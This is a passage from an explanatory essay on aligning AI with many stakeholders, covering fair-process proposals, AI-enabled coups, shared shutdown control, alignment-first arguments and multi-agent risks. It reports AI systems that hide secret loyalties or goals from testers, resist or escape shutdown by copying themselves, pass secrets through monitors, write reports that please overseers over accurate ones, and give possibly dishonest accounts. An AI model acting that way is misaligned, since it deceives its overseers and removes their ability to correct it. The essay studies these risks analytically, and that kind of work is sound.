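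The idea behind the fair-process answer comes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues that the task is to find fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, without first having to discover the true morality. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) adds that a system's operation has to be justified to the people it affects. A developer can't do this just by saying that the system followed its user's intentions, or that it is helpful, honest and harmless. These standards also leave too much open when a system deals with several parties at once.

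*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* objects that this only moves the problem from choosing the right values to defining a fair process. That may still be progress, because people often accept losing an election while still rejecting the winner's values. But whoever designs the process gains some of the power it was meant to share.

One proposal is to have people choose an AI system's principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have under them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Participants who did not know their position chose a principle that made the AI prioritize the worst-off more often than those who did, and they more often stood by that choice on reflection. The researchers attribute this to greater concern for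 fairness and found that political views and attitudes to risk did not explain it.

The experiment suggests that a procedure can change which rules the public asks for. It is less informative about existential risks, because the participants were choosing principles for a study and no developer had promised to follow them. A company leading a race also knows its position, so it may have little interest in the rules it would have chosen without that knowledge.

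Even rules that everybody accepts need interpreting. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the written principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used for training. The rules "protect the public" and "respect the elected government" would not determine whether a system should side with the safety agency or the defence ministry. The system would have to choose during use, and Razeghi warns that auditors can miss such choices if they test it on answers unlike those it gives after deployment.

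Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, doubt that involving more people in training can make controversial decisions legitimate. They would hold AI accountable the way societies hold unelected officials accountable. A public health official, for example, works for an institution under democratic control and has to give reasons, which people can challenge. This kind of accountability suits decisions that a court or a new government can reverse. It offers much less protection against a decision that ends in human extinction, unless people can challenge the decision before anyone carries it out.

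### A system that obeys only a few people

All these answers assume that leaders are willing to listen to others. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what might happen if leaders are not. They think a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. The most likely culprits, in their view, are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The AI they have in mind is better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

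Davidson and colleagues describe several ways such AI would make a coup easier. The simplest is open loyalty to one leader. A leader who replaced soldiers and civil servants with AI that answered only to him would no longer have to fear that they might refuse orders or go on strike. Competition between armies might lead governments to adopt such AI before adequate safeguards were in place.

Loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have his AI workforce build the next generation of systems to serve him while appearing to serve everybody. Those systems could build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which an army might eventually use. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them. Testers might not detect a secret loyalty, especially if the company was far ahead of the people checking its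 work.

Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves. They could use millions of very capable systems to develop weapons without employing anyone who might warn the public, or to hack into an army's existing robots. They might not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that stopped the rest from intervening.

An openly loyal system in this scenario may be perfectly aligned in the narrow sense, and better alignment would make it more useful to its leader. A secretly loyal system deceives most of the people who think they are its principals, so audits that look for hidden goals could help against it. Such audits would not help against a leader who gives orders openly, so Davidson and colleagues also want protections that no single leader can remove, such as government oversight and terms of service that the software enforces.

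Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on abilities that AI may not have for some time. Davidson and colleagues still consider the risk about as important as the risk of AI itself taking over, and much more neglected. Their critics mostly accept that the danger is real but question its implications.

One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that preventing human takeovers could be harmful. Suppose a takeover by AI would destroy all the value of the future and a takeover by a person only a tenth of it. A coup that reliably prevented the AI takeover would then be the lesser evil if the AI takeover was otherwise more than 10% likely.

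Another participant replied that a successful coup would mostly happen in cases where AI was not going to take over. The plotter has to trust AI with seizing power, and he can't easily have people check on it because most people oppose him. Misaligned systems could keep the power for themselves, so if they hand it to him, alignment has probably worked. Suppose the systems have a 50% chance of being misaligned, and misaligned systems take over with or without a coup. A coup then prevents no AI takeovers and makes the other half of cases worse. The reply is strong if misaligned AI would act at once, but another comment pointed out that such AI might keep a human ruler in place for as long as he was useful.

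Other commenters worried about the remedies. A government could use fear of a coup to put its own allies in charge of AI companies. Hackers could impersonate the few people a system obeyed, however trustworthy those people were. A country that prevented a coup at home could still use obedient AI to dominate people abroad, who would have no vote in the matter. One commenter suggested control by the United Nations for this reason.

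Another proposal was to build AI that refuses to help with coups, whoever asks. This would remove the need for a trustworthy leader, but a critic objected that people could not correct the system if its values turned out to be terrible. Refusing one kind of order is much less drastic than enforcing a whole set of values, and a system could refuse to help with a coup while still letting its overseers change it or turn it off. The difficulty is deciding which overseers may remove the refusal.

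### Would shared control cause deadlock?

Requiring several parties' consent is the most direct protection against a single leader. Critch and Krueger give the example of a computer program that runs only after several users enter their passwords. Two rival institutes could also give each other some control over how each uses a new technology, or stakeholders could keep different parts of a system in separate places.

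Getting approval from several stakeholders takes time. A system that waits for five approvals will lose business to one that needs only one, and could lose a war to it. Stakeholders may also block each other. If five stakeholders each independently object to a random 10% of proposals, only 59% of proposals get everyone's consent (0.9^5). With ten stakeholders, the figure is 35%. Critch and Krueger worry that stakeholders might shut a system down so often that it would no longer be worth sharing.

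Part of the reply is that the parties don't have to approve every action. They can agree on limits in advance and let the system act quickly within them. They can also choose different rules for different decisions, so that expanding a system's powers needs wide agreement but stopping it does not. Suppose five overseers watch a system, each has an 80% chance of noticing a real malfunction, and each has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm in any month. If they judge independently, the rule for shutting the system down makes a big difference:

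| Who must agree to a shutdown | Chance of stopping a real malfunction | Chance of a mistaken shutdown in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Any one overseer | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| Any three | 94% | 0.008% |
| All five | 33% | Almost zero |

Letting any three overseers jointly shut the system down avoids nearly all the mistaken shutdowns and still catches most malfunctions. The advantage shrinks if the overseers rely on the same information or defer to one another, because they then tend to miss the same malfunctions.

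A committee member who suspects the system is dangerous may hesitate to propose shutting it down if the system could find out and make itself harder to stop. Critch and Krueger therefore want committees to be able to meet without the system's knowledge. This conflicts with their suggestion that the system could save time by predicting what the committee would decide after a longer discussion. A system that can do this well may also be able to manipulate the committee.

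A group that shares control is still at a disadvantage against a rival that does not. Waiting for agreement is safe only if the rival waits too, or if the group is far enough ahead to keep its lead despite the delay. Shared control within one project therefore works best alongside agreements between rival firms or states.

The right to shut a system down also becomes a threat once enough people depend on that system. If the system ran hospitals and power stations, a stakeholder with this right could demand almost anything in return for leaving it on. Critch and Krueger would give the right only to secure and trustworthy institutions and make it revocable. They also see the problem as a reason not to build AI whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

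## Could aligned AI systems solve the remaining problems for us?

Rivals who want to share control or slow down together have to reach agreements, often with people they don't trust. Some researchers think that trustworthy AI would make this much easier. They see solving technical alignment as the best way to help with conflicts between companies and countries too, so they think it should come first.

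### The case for putting alignment first

In a comment on Critch's 2020 survey, Christiano described two ways that methods for aligning AI with one person could serve many people. Firms and governments could use the same methods to make AI serve them as organisations. AI systems that each represent one person could also take part in existing institutions, such as markets and democracies. He added that aligned AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements.

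For example, suppose the boards of the two insurers that dropped human review asked their AI systems how both companies could get back to earning 3 instead of 1. Loyal systems could propose a contract that lets each insurer inspect the other's claims records and fines whichever drops review. In the discussion of the Production Web, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that even if the first aligned systems are bad at cooperating, people could ask them to design systems that are good at it. She thought this was plausible but needed more research.

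Carl Shulman, who co-developed the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, was more confident. He argued that superintelligent advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated AI was likely to kill them along with everyone else. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of the world's output of about $130 trillion, and China another $14 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and could accept a large safety tax and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk, unless AI allowed tiny firms or countries to match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

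Good institutions, though, might achieve little without alignment. Laws work because officials can inspect companies, punish them and replace people who break the rules. If AI systems did most of this work and pursued ends that nobody chose, inspection reports might be false and nobody might be able to enforce the law. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano compared this to delegating work to 100 billion employees who seize the machinery their employer would have used to replace them, rather than embezzling a little money. The employer then has no other workforce, and the employees can stop any attempt to dismiss them.

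### Why good advice might not be enough

An AI adviser loyal to its company may tell it to keep racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms will race if the risk of disaster is low enough, and that racing is no longer a stable outcome if the risk is high enough. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Advisers could help most in this middle range, where each firm would hold back if it were sure the other would too. At low risk, honest advisers would tell both firms to race. The model counts only the firms' own profits, so the firms could accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else.

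Leaders can also ignore good advice. Krueger points out that scientists have agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years, with little result. Shulman expects leaders to respond better to the prospect of their own imminent death, as they have with nuclear weapons. That is plausible if the adviser can say that disaster is near and likely, but a leader may decide to accept a 2% risk. Shulman concedes that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thinks they probably wouldn't.

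The advice might also come too late. An AI system that can work out how to keep a treaty from collapsing may already be capable enough to be dangerous, and people would have to build it before it could advise them. Shulman doubts that training groups of AI agents to cooperate is especially useful, partly because he thinks the more important coordination problems come earlier, between people who are still developing the technology. If he is right, superhuman advisers won't exist yet when people need them most.

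Another commenter imagined a war between two countries with loyal AI systems. Each government wrongly believes that its system is an expert at bargaining. Each system honestly recommends making threats that take effect automatically, something triggers them, and the fighting moves too fast for people to stop it. Shulman answered that a system powerful enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast this outcome. The commenter replied that leaders might trust a system with bargaining because it had done well at other things, and that they might need research on cooperation between AI systems to find out how well it bargains. This is a fair point, because a system can try hard to do what its principal wants and still be bad at it.

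If an AI system advises one side in a negotiation, the other side has to trust it too. Critch wants developers to build AI systems that fit into society from the start, meaning that outsiders can see what a system is doing and that it is useful and fair. Otherwise, he expects disputes over whom each system favours to make politics less stable. He thinks existential risk won't fall below 3% or 1% unless AI systems have this quality, and that making them more loyal to their users won't provide it.

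### What AI has done so far

AI systems have already done small parts of this work, as when Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents made truces. AI also helps people study coordination. For *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) used Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations for a model of AI policy. This can speed up research, but a government still has to act on the results.

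AI can also help investigators work through more records than they could easily read themselves. For example, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack on Hugging Face, but couldn't be sure that the model's account was honest. This supports the alignment-first view, because an AI inspector that might lie is of limited use however good the inspection rules are.

Using AI to keep agreements between rivals is still a proposal. Holden Karnofsky, who later pushed for the change in Anthropic's policy on pausing, has suggested that competing AI projects could let each other's AI systems look for signs of danger. Ideally the systems would report only what was relevant to safety, so that neither project learned the other's trade secrets. Such reports might encourage caution, but news that a rival was being careless might also lead a company to take fewer precautions itself. In *Falling Behind Drives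 Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants' choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices.

### Does better alignment mainly bring deployment forward?

Critch argues that alignment research can be unhelpful. In 2024 he wrote that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies immediately use them to ship products and build better tools for their own developers. A model that obeys its user can also help that user build a more dangerous model. He doesn't think speed is always bad, and he was glad OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly because it helped the public see how fast AI was advancing.

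In his earlier exchange with Christiano, Critch made a stronger claim about robustness research, which aims to keep AI reliable when conditions differ from those in training. He thought companies release a system roughly when it reaches a certain level of reliability. If so, better methods bring the release date forward but leave the released system no more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

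The difference matters a lot. Suppose a system scores 60 for reliability and 60 for speed, and each score rises by five points a year. A discovery then adds ten points to reliability at once. The effect depends on how the company decides when to release:

| Company releases the system | Without the discovery | With the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| When reliability reaches 70 | In two years, with reliability 70 | Now, with reliability 70 |
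| When reliability and speed add up to 140 | In two years, with reliability 70 | In one year, with reliability 75 |
| In two years, to match a rival | In two years, with reliability 70 | In two years, with reliability 80 |

Critch's claim holds fully only in the first row. In the second, the discovery makes release both earlier and safer. In the third, competition has already fixed the release date, so the entire benefit of the discovery is greater reliability, unless the company uses it as a reason to cut other precautions, as some developers do in the race models.

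Christiano also noticed that the Production Web doesn't fit Critch's claim. Companies in that story adopt less reliably aligned systems because they are more capable, which they wouldn't do if they insisted on a fixed level of reliability. Critch replied that companies do require a certain level of reliability, but only enough for a system to give its owners an advantage, which is less than a world economy would need to keep humanity alive. This reply weakens his claim, because once systems reach that low level, their release date depends on something else. More alignment research would then make the released systems safer without making companies release them sooner.

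OpenAI's decisions in 2026 slightly favour Critch's view. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that reliability can decide whether a model is released, and a fixed reliability threshold for release would explain why GPT-6.2 was mostly no better aligned than GPT-6. But two release decisions by one company are very little evidence. Critch and Christiano left this question unresolved, and Critch noted that confidentiality agreements cover much of the relevant information about companies' plans.

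In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, used a similar mechanism to argue *for* alignment research. He thought that even someone who only wanted to beat China to powerful AI should invest in it, because society wouldn't let anyone deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He compared the likely reaction to the one to COVID-19 in early 2020, when most people seemed to ignore the virus and then, a few weeks later, America locked down. He expected the response to AI to be clumsy but intense, so a developer would need an alignment method clear enough for broad agreement that it worked.

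If Aschenbrenner is right, better alignment does bring deployment forward, but only because the public has refused to accept anything less safe. How reassuring this is depends on what the public asks for. Karnofsky warns that making AI safe enough to sell may take much less work, and a different kind of work, than making it safe from catastrophe. Training that punishes bad behaviour might teach a system to hide it until people could no longer stop the system. The public might then be satisfied with a system that had only learned to pass its tests.

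### A careful developer among careless ones

Karnofsky uses the term "deployment problem" for the choice facing a developer that is close to building extremely powerful AI. Moving fast may cause a catastrophe, but moving slowly may let somebody less careful get there first. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners. Even a developer whose system is powerful and safe still has to decide what to do about other developers.

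A simple calculation shows how hard the choice can be. Suppose a careful developer's system carries a 2% risk of catastrophe if released today, and six more months of work would cut this to 0.5%. In those six months, a careless rival might release a system with a 20% risk, which the careful developer could prevent by releasing first. If the chance of the rival getting there first is q, the total risk from waiting is

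0.5% × (1 − q) + 20% × q.

This is less than 2% only if q is below about 8%. If the rival's system carries a 5% risk instead, waiting is safer whenever q is below 33%. The right decision therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the rival's system is, and a company that wants to release its own product has a motive to exaggerate that danger.

The calculation also assumes that releasing first would stop the rival. If the rival carries on regardless, the careful developer has only added another risk. Karnofsky describes several ways safe AI might make dangerous AI less harmful. Safe AI could find and patch security flaws before a dangerous system exploits them, and a misaligned system would have more trouble making money or gaining allies if it had to compete with safe systems of similar ability. He also suggests sharing safety techniques widely while protecting the models themselves from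 theft.

These defensive uses are a strong argument for alignment research, because an alignment method could then protect people even from developers who refuse to use it. But Karnofsky doesn't think a method alone would be enough. Even if making a powerful system safe took only about 10% more effort, he would find this "pretty nerve-wracking" because so many developers might skip the extra work.

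### Where would one more researcher help most?

Christiano himself has said that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. He and Critch disagree mostly over what an additional researcher should do about it.

Critch's case depends on alignment being less neglected than problems that involve several parties, such as bargaining between companies. He expects technology companies to pay for much of the necessary alignment research anyway, because they badly want AI systems that do what they ask. He would therefore direct new researchers to the multi-party problems, but he doesn't ask people already working on alignment to leave it. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

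In his 2020 survey, Critch scored research areas out of ten for how much new work would help existential safety and how neglected they were. He called the scores "entirely subjective". These are some of them:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect he expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changing conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning a user's preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
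| Understanding how models work inside | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Training several agents together | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Combining many people's preferences | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Making AI developers and systems accountable | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch doesn't always give problems with many parties higher helpfulness scores. Understanding how models work inside, which he classed as work for one user and one system, ties for the highest score. Training several agents together scores only 2 because he expects companies to use it mostly to run fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people.

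Christiano agrees that coordination matters but doubts that these technical fields are the best way to improve it. He would rather improve existing institutions directly. He calls this one of the most important things anyone can do, although he doesn't think computer scientists are the best people to do it. He also wants AI to become better at tasks that help guide society, relative to its other abilities. Apart from alignment, he considers research on this one of the most important kinds for improving AI's effects.

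How neglected each problem is also has to be weighed against how much it limits the chance of survival. Suppose humanity survives only if alignment works and institutions then cope with aligned AI. If alignment has a 40% chance of working and institutions would then have an 80% chance of coping, the chance of survival is 32%. Raising alignment's chance by ten percentage points brings the chance of survival to 40%, while raising institutions' chance by ten brings it only to 36%. If the starting figures were swapped, work on institutions would help more. Someone who shares Shulman's view would put the figure for institutions close to 100%, because aligned advisers would help them cope, leaving little for anyone else to improve, while Critch would put it much lower.

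A researcher may still do more good in the field with the less promising figures if it is so neglected that one person can make a big difference. But work within alignment can be neglected too. In Gan's baseline scenario, only 5% of computing power goes into safety research. Moving computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service. These figures come from assumptions, not measurements, and the benefits are harder to predict if safety research also makes AI more capable.

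Customers pay mainly for safety they can notice, so companies have less reason to fund research into whether a model would deceive people only when it could get away with it. A new researcher who takes Critch's argument about neglect seriously could therefore still choose to work on alignment, as long as she picks a part that companies would otherwise leave undone.

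## What technical research follows from the argument?

A researcher who wants to work on the problems that alignment leaves open can start with the 29 research directions that Critch and Krueger described in 2020. They sorted the directions by the four kinds of delegation, and then by three things a person needs in order to delegate safely. In their example, a chief executive has to understand what her employee can do (comprehension), explain what she wants (instruction), and be able to stop him if he ignores or misunderstands her, such as by cancelling his access to the company's computers (control).

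| Number of directions | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

They expect findings about one user and one system to help with the harder cases, and findings about comprehension to help with instruction and control. But they also expect one successful system to lead quickly to many, so research for the lower rows, where their list has the fewest entries, has to start early.

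The table has a zero because the paper describes how shutting down a group of AI systems could go wrong but leaves research directions for the problem to future researchers. Shutting down a whole group could cause harm that shutting down one system would not, just as a hospital can cope when one doctor is out sick but not when all of them are. Stopping most of a group can also be more dangerous than leaving it alone, because the systems still running may depend on the ones that stopped. A pilot, for example, can normally take off safely, but not while the air traffic controllers are on strike. An agent might also send a copy of itself to another machine before anyone turned it off.

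### Reports from thousands of agents

Suppose one company's AI systems make huge numbers of profitable deals. Somebody has to check whether the deals together create a danger, such as runaway pollution. If the systems don't produce records that people can read, the company must either slow them down or give up oversight. Critch and Krueger suggest organising AI systems like the staff of a large firm. Agents acting as middle managers would summarise the work of the agents below them, and any agent that was unsure what to do would pass the question up.

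A hierarchy lets a few people oversee many agents. If each overseer has ten subordinates, three levels of overseers can cover 1,000 agents. Critch and Krueger see advantages in having a person at every level, partly because existing laws can hold people in such positions responsible. Staffing all three levels with people would take 111 people (100 + 10 + 1), while using AI managers below the top would take only one. They warn that companies may leave people out to save time or avoid accountability, in which case research on such hierarchies would mostly make the systems more capable.

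Summaries also lose information. If each report leaves out a serious warning 10% of the time, only about 73% of warnings get through three reports to the top (0.9^3). And an agent trained to write reports that satisfy its overseers may learn to make them convincing instead of accurate.

### Plans for people who disagree about the facts

Stakeholders who share one AI system may disagree about facts as well as aims, and discussion may not resolve their disagreements. Critch and Krueger propose research on AI that can still find a plan everyone can accept.

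For example, a developer might think a new system has a 90% chance of passing a safety trial, while a safety agency thinks it has a 10% chance. If they toss a coin to decide whose release terms apply, each has a 50% chance of getting its way. If they instead agree that the developer's terms apply after a pass and the agency's after a failure, each thinks it has a 90% chance of getting its way. Both therefore prefer the second plan, even though they still disagree about the system. In 2017, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell worked out what form such plans must take so that no other plan looks better to one party without looking worse to another.

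Either the developer or the agency will be disappointed and may want to back out, so the plan needs a way to hold them both to it. The plan also works only for facts that come to light in time. If the two disagree about whether releasing a system would kill everyone, they can't release it to find out whose terms apply, because if the agency is right, nobody will be left to apply its terms.

Critch and Krueger name two possible side effects. Someone could use the same techniques to manipulate people into accepting a plan. And if people no longer had to settle their factual disagreements to get things done, they would have less reason to find out the truth.

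### Human-compatible equilibria

People won't stay involved, even with good reports and plans, if there is always an incentive to replace them. Critch and Krueger give the example of a business owner who writes a blog to attract customers. Her competitors pay specialists to get their blogs ranked higher in search results. To keep up, she lets specialists choose her layout, then choose her headlines, and finally write the whole blog. A "human-compatible equilibrium" is a role in which there is little or no incentive to replace the person with an AI system.

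To study such roles, Critch and Krueger start from games between computer programs that can read each other's code. Two programs are in a *program equilibrium* if neither owner, after seeing the other's program, would gain by replacing her own. Reading code could help the two insurers, which earned 3 each when both kept human review but only 1 each when both dropped it. Suppose each hands the decision to this program:

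*Keep review if the other company's program is identical to this one. Otherwise, drop it.*

Both companies keep review and earn 3. If one switches to any other program, its rival drops review, so the company that switched earns at most 1. Neither gains by switching, and no outside authority has to enforce the outcome.

This program is fragile, because one extra space in the rival's code would make it drop review. A better program would keep review whenever it can prove that the other will too. This seems circular, since each proof depends on the other program's decision, and if each program simply ran the other to see what it would do, neither would finish. In 2019 Critch showed that programs that search for proofs can avoid this loop and cooperate, using a generalisation of Löb's theorem in logic. Today's AI models are far too large and opaque for anyone to prove much about their decisions,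 so this remains theoretical.

A person has no code to show. Critch and Krueger therefore add a program that stands in for her. Let H be the person, Q an AI system she deals with, and P a program that models her decisions. The three form a human-compatible equilibrium if

- P and Q are in a program equilibrium, and
- P's dealings with Q are an excellent prediction of H's dealings with Q.

Q could then rely on its forecast of what H will do, much as the insurers' programs rely on each other's code. This might keep AI systems from excluding people merely because nobody can prove that people are trustworthy. Critch and Krueger suggest starting with models of human decision-making from cognitive science and finding out which games have such an equilibrium.

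There may be none in many games, because people are slower than machines, make worse decisions or can't show their reasoning. A rule that rewards only humans would trivially create one, and Critch and Krueger ask whether there are any others. Their proposal is also awkward because a program that predicts a person's decisions that well could probably make them in her place, and faster.

An equilibrium is not necessarily good, since two programs that always drop review are also in equilibrium. Critch and Krueger also warn that this research could help people build groups of AI systems that interact very stably with each other but badly with humans.

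Their other directions come with similar warnings:

| Direction | Problem | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable machine language | People can't follow what AI systems tell each other | Messages that look clear may hide information |
| Purpose inheritance | A safe system may build an unsafe one | The same methods could pass on harmful purposes |
| Capacity oversight criteria | Nobody knows what resources are enough to build prepotent AI | Developers may stay just below the published limits |
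| Reimplementation security | Somebody may modify a system to remove its safeguards | A dangerous system could use the same methods to resist repair |

### Showing that a rule is feasible

When Critch scored ten research fields in 2020, he thought technical work helped mainly by showing in advance that AI companies could meet a demand the public was going to make. A company can easily dismiss a proposed rule as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but less easily if they already exist. Critch therefore gave his top scores for helpfulness to accountability and to understanding how models work inside.

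He gave 6 out of 10 to research on fairness and on how people interact with robots, and 4 to preventing side effects. Most work on side effects dealt with accidents, which he considered easier to avoid than externalities. He thought externalities that several parties cause together were the hardest to avoid, because courts find it easier to punish a harm when one party is responsible.

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their decisions, scored only 3 for helpfulness but 8 for educational value, the highest of the ten. Critch thought it did the best job of making people question their assumptions about safety.

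These scores date from two years before ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. Nobody has checked whether research in the higher-scoring fields did more good. Some public demands are also bad, such as calls for rules that protect established companies from newcomers, and showing that companies could meet those demands would not help.

Critch gave a low score to training several agents together because he feared fleets of fast-moving machines. That score looks more justified now that a single test can involve 1,200 agents. He thought the most promising projects were those that taught separately trained agents to cooperate even while competing, but he worried that these too might help machines collude and gradually exclude people.

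### Making AI systems better at cooperating

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) made cooperation a research programme in its own right. Its goal was to help AI systems, and the people using them, understand what others want and will do, communicate, make believable commitments, and build institutions such as rules and reputations that support cooperation. A researcher might measure success by pairing an agent with unfamiliar partners and adding up what they all gain.

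That measure would not capture Critch's worry. An agent that can commit itself could help the insurers keep human review, but it could also help competing sellers keep their prices high. In such a test, the sellers' joint profit would rise, and so would their score for cooperation. Any test of cooperative skill therefore has to count the effects on customers and other outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge the danger of collusion, and also that skills useful for cooperation can be useful for coercion; for example, an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats.

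*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) groups these dangers by the agents' goals. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal interfere with each other, as the shopkeeper's pricing and stock programs did. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as the insurers' did. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as the ones that fixed prices did. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because a better communication channel may fix miscoordination but make collusion easier.

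Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The last column gives examples of what a laboratory could measure for each.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | How many good deals fail when facts are private |
| Network effects | The connections between agents spread changes | How many agents repeat one false message |
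| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours some behaviour | Whether deceptive agents win more business |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions feed on each other | How far prices swing after a small shock |
| Commitment problems | Agents can't make promises that others believe | How often agents break agreements |
| Emergent agency | A group gains goals or abilities that its members lack | Which tasks only the group can do |
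| Multi-agent security | Groups create new openings for attack | Whether agents can pass secrets through a monitor |

A list like this helps researchers notice what they haven't tested. It doesn't show how likely each problem is or how much it contributes to existential risk.

### Identifying agents and fencing them in

Some safeguards don't require changing the agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues propose shared technical systems that would connect an agent's actions to its user or another responsible party, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. Their examples include identifiers for agents, channels reserved for agents' traffic, and ways to undo what an agent has done.

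In the Medicare case, Services Australia could have used an identifier on each request to learn whose agent was using its portal and whom to contact. This would help only if the portal rejected agents without identifiers, since an agent that breaks into a system could also omit its identifier. The portal would then need to tell agents from people, and people may not want to prove who they are every time they look something up. Identifiers are less useful for harm that nobody in particular caused. For example, they could show that 4,000 navigation apps sent cars down the same street, but not who should have sent fewer cars.

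*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), concerns the larger danger that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a group of limited agents with complementary skills, rather than as the one powerful model many people expect. A developer who tested every agent separately could miss it. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents trade inside "sandbox economies", which are partly or wholly closed off from the human economy. Designers would set the market's rules, keep records that people can audit, and track each agent's reputation.

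Researchers could use such an economy to measure what a group of agents can do before it gets access to the outside world. But the agents would earn little for their owners inside it, so competition would push companies to give them that access, and a rival that never used a sandbox would have a head start.

### How small is the field?

Work on many stakeholders and many systems draws on both AI safety and AI ethics, but few papers connect the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They used an AI model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. Only 59 papers (1.7%) fell into the category of serious attempts to bridge the fields, and papers on groups of AI systems can be only some of those 59.

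These figures are a poor measure of multi-agent research itself. About 95% of the papers counted as "disengaged", but a technical paper on teams of agents could get that label because it never mentions ethics. The ethics papers came from two conferences, and the safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so the sample would mostly miss work published in economics or game theory. The search also ended in July 2025, before Anthropic and others published their experiments on agent teams in 2026.

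### Opponents that adapt

People, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response to what a model does, but a standard benchmark stays the same however well the model does on it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers therefore learn too little from tests against a fixed world. They imagine AI assistants that learn to make phantom restaurant bookings for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables in fully booked restaurants stand empty.

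A simple calculation shows how large the error can be, even without the overbooking. Suppose 100 diners want 50 tables, each diner's assistant sends one request, and restaurants choose requests at random. Each diner then has a 50% chance of getting a table. If only one assistant sends two requests, its user's chance rises to about 75%, which would look like a big improvement in a test against past bookings. But if every assistant sends two, there are 200 requests for 50 tables, and each request has a 25% chance. About 44% of diners then get a table (1 − 0.75^2), which is fewer than before, because about six of them hold two tables and leave one empty.

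The "train-test-deploy gap" is Trivedi and colleagues' term for the difference between a system's performance on past data and its performance once others have responded to it. The gap here is 31 percentage points, although every assistant did what its user wanted. Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable systems to make the problem worse, because those systems exploit old patterns more heavily and give others a stronger reason to change.

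They also object to treating cooperation as one more skill for a model to learn. They see it as the process by which a society settles on a good arrangement when several are possible, so researchers should design institutions and the AI together. For example, charging a deposit for every restaurant booking would probably do more good than making an assistant more considerate.

Their objection fits the booking example well. It is less convincing for teams that serve one user, where better training or a clearer division of responsibility can remove much of the harm. Adaptive opponents also make a test harder to repeat, since two systems may face different opponents by the end. A developer could keep some fixed opponents for comparison and add adaptive ones to look for unexpected behavior.

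### Testing a team before release

Suppose a developer wants to sell insurers a team of five agents that settles claims. A manager divides the work among agents that read the policy, estimate the cost, look for fraud and write to the customer. The developer could vary four things:

| What varies | Versions to test |
|---|---|
| Roles | One agent is responsible for the safety of the whole result, or nobody is |
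| Model mix | All copies of one model, a mix of two models, or one agent from another supplier |
| Incentives | Instructions stress accuracy, or they stress savings |
| Order | The fraud agent speaks first, the cost agent speaks first, or all answer separately |

This gives 36 arrangements (2 × 3 × 2 × 3). The developer should also have a single agent handle whole claims, and have single agents do each narrow job alone, to tell whether a fault comes from the teamwork or the narrow job.

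The test claims should have known right answers. Some should contain temptations, such as a missing document that an agent could get most quickly by breaking into a hospital's computer. The hospital must of course be fictional, and somebody should check that the agents can't reach a real one. The developer would then measure:

- how often the team wrongly refuses a valid claim or pays a false one
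- whether a warning from any agent reaches the final decision
- whether the agents miss the same mistakes
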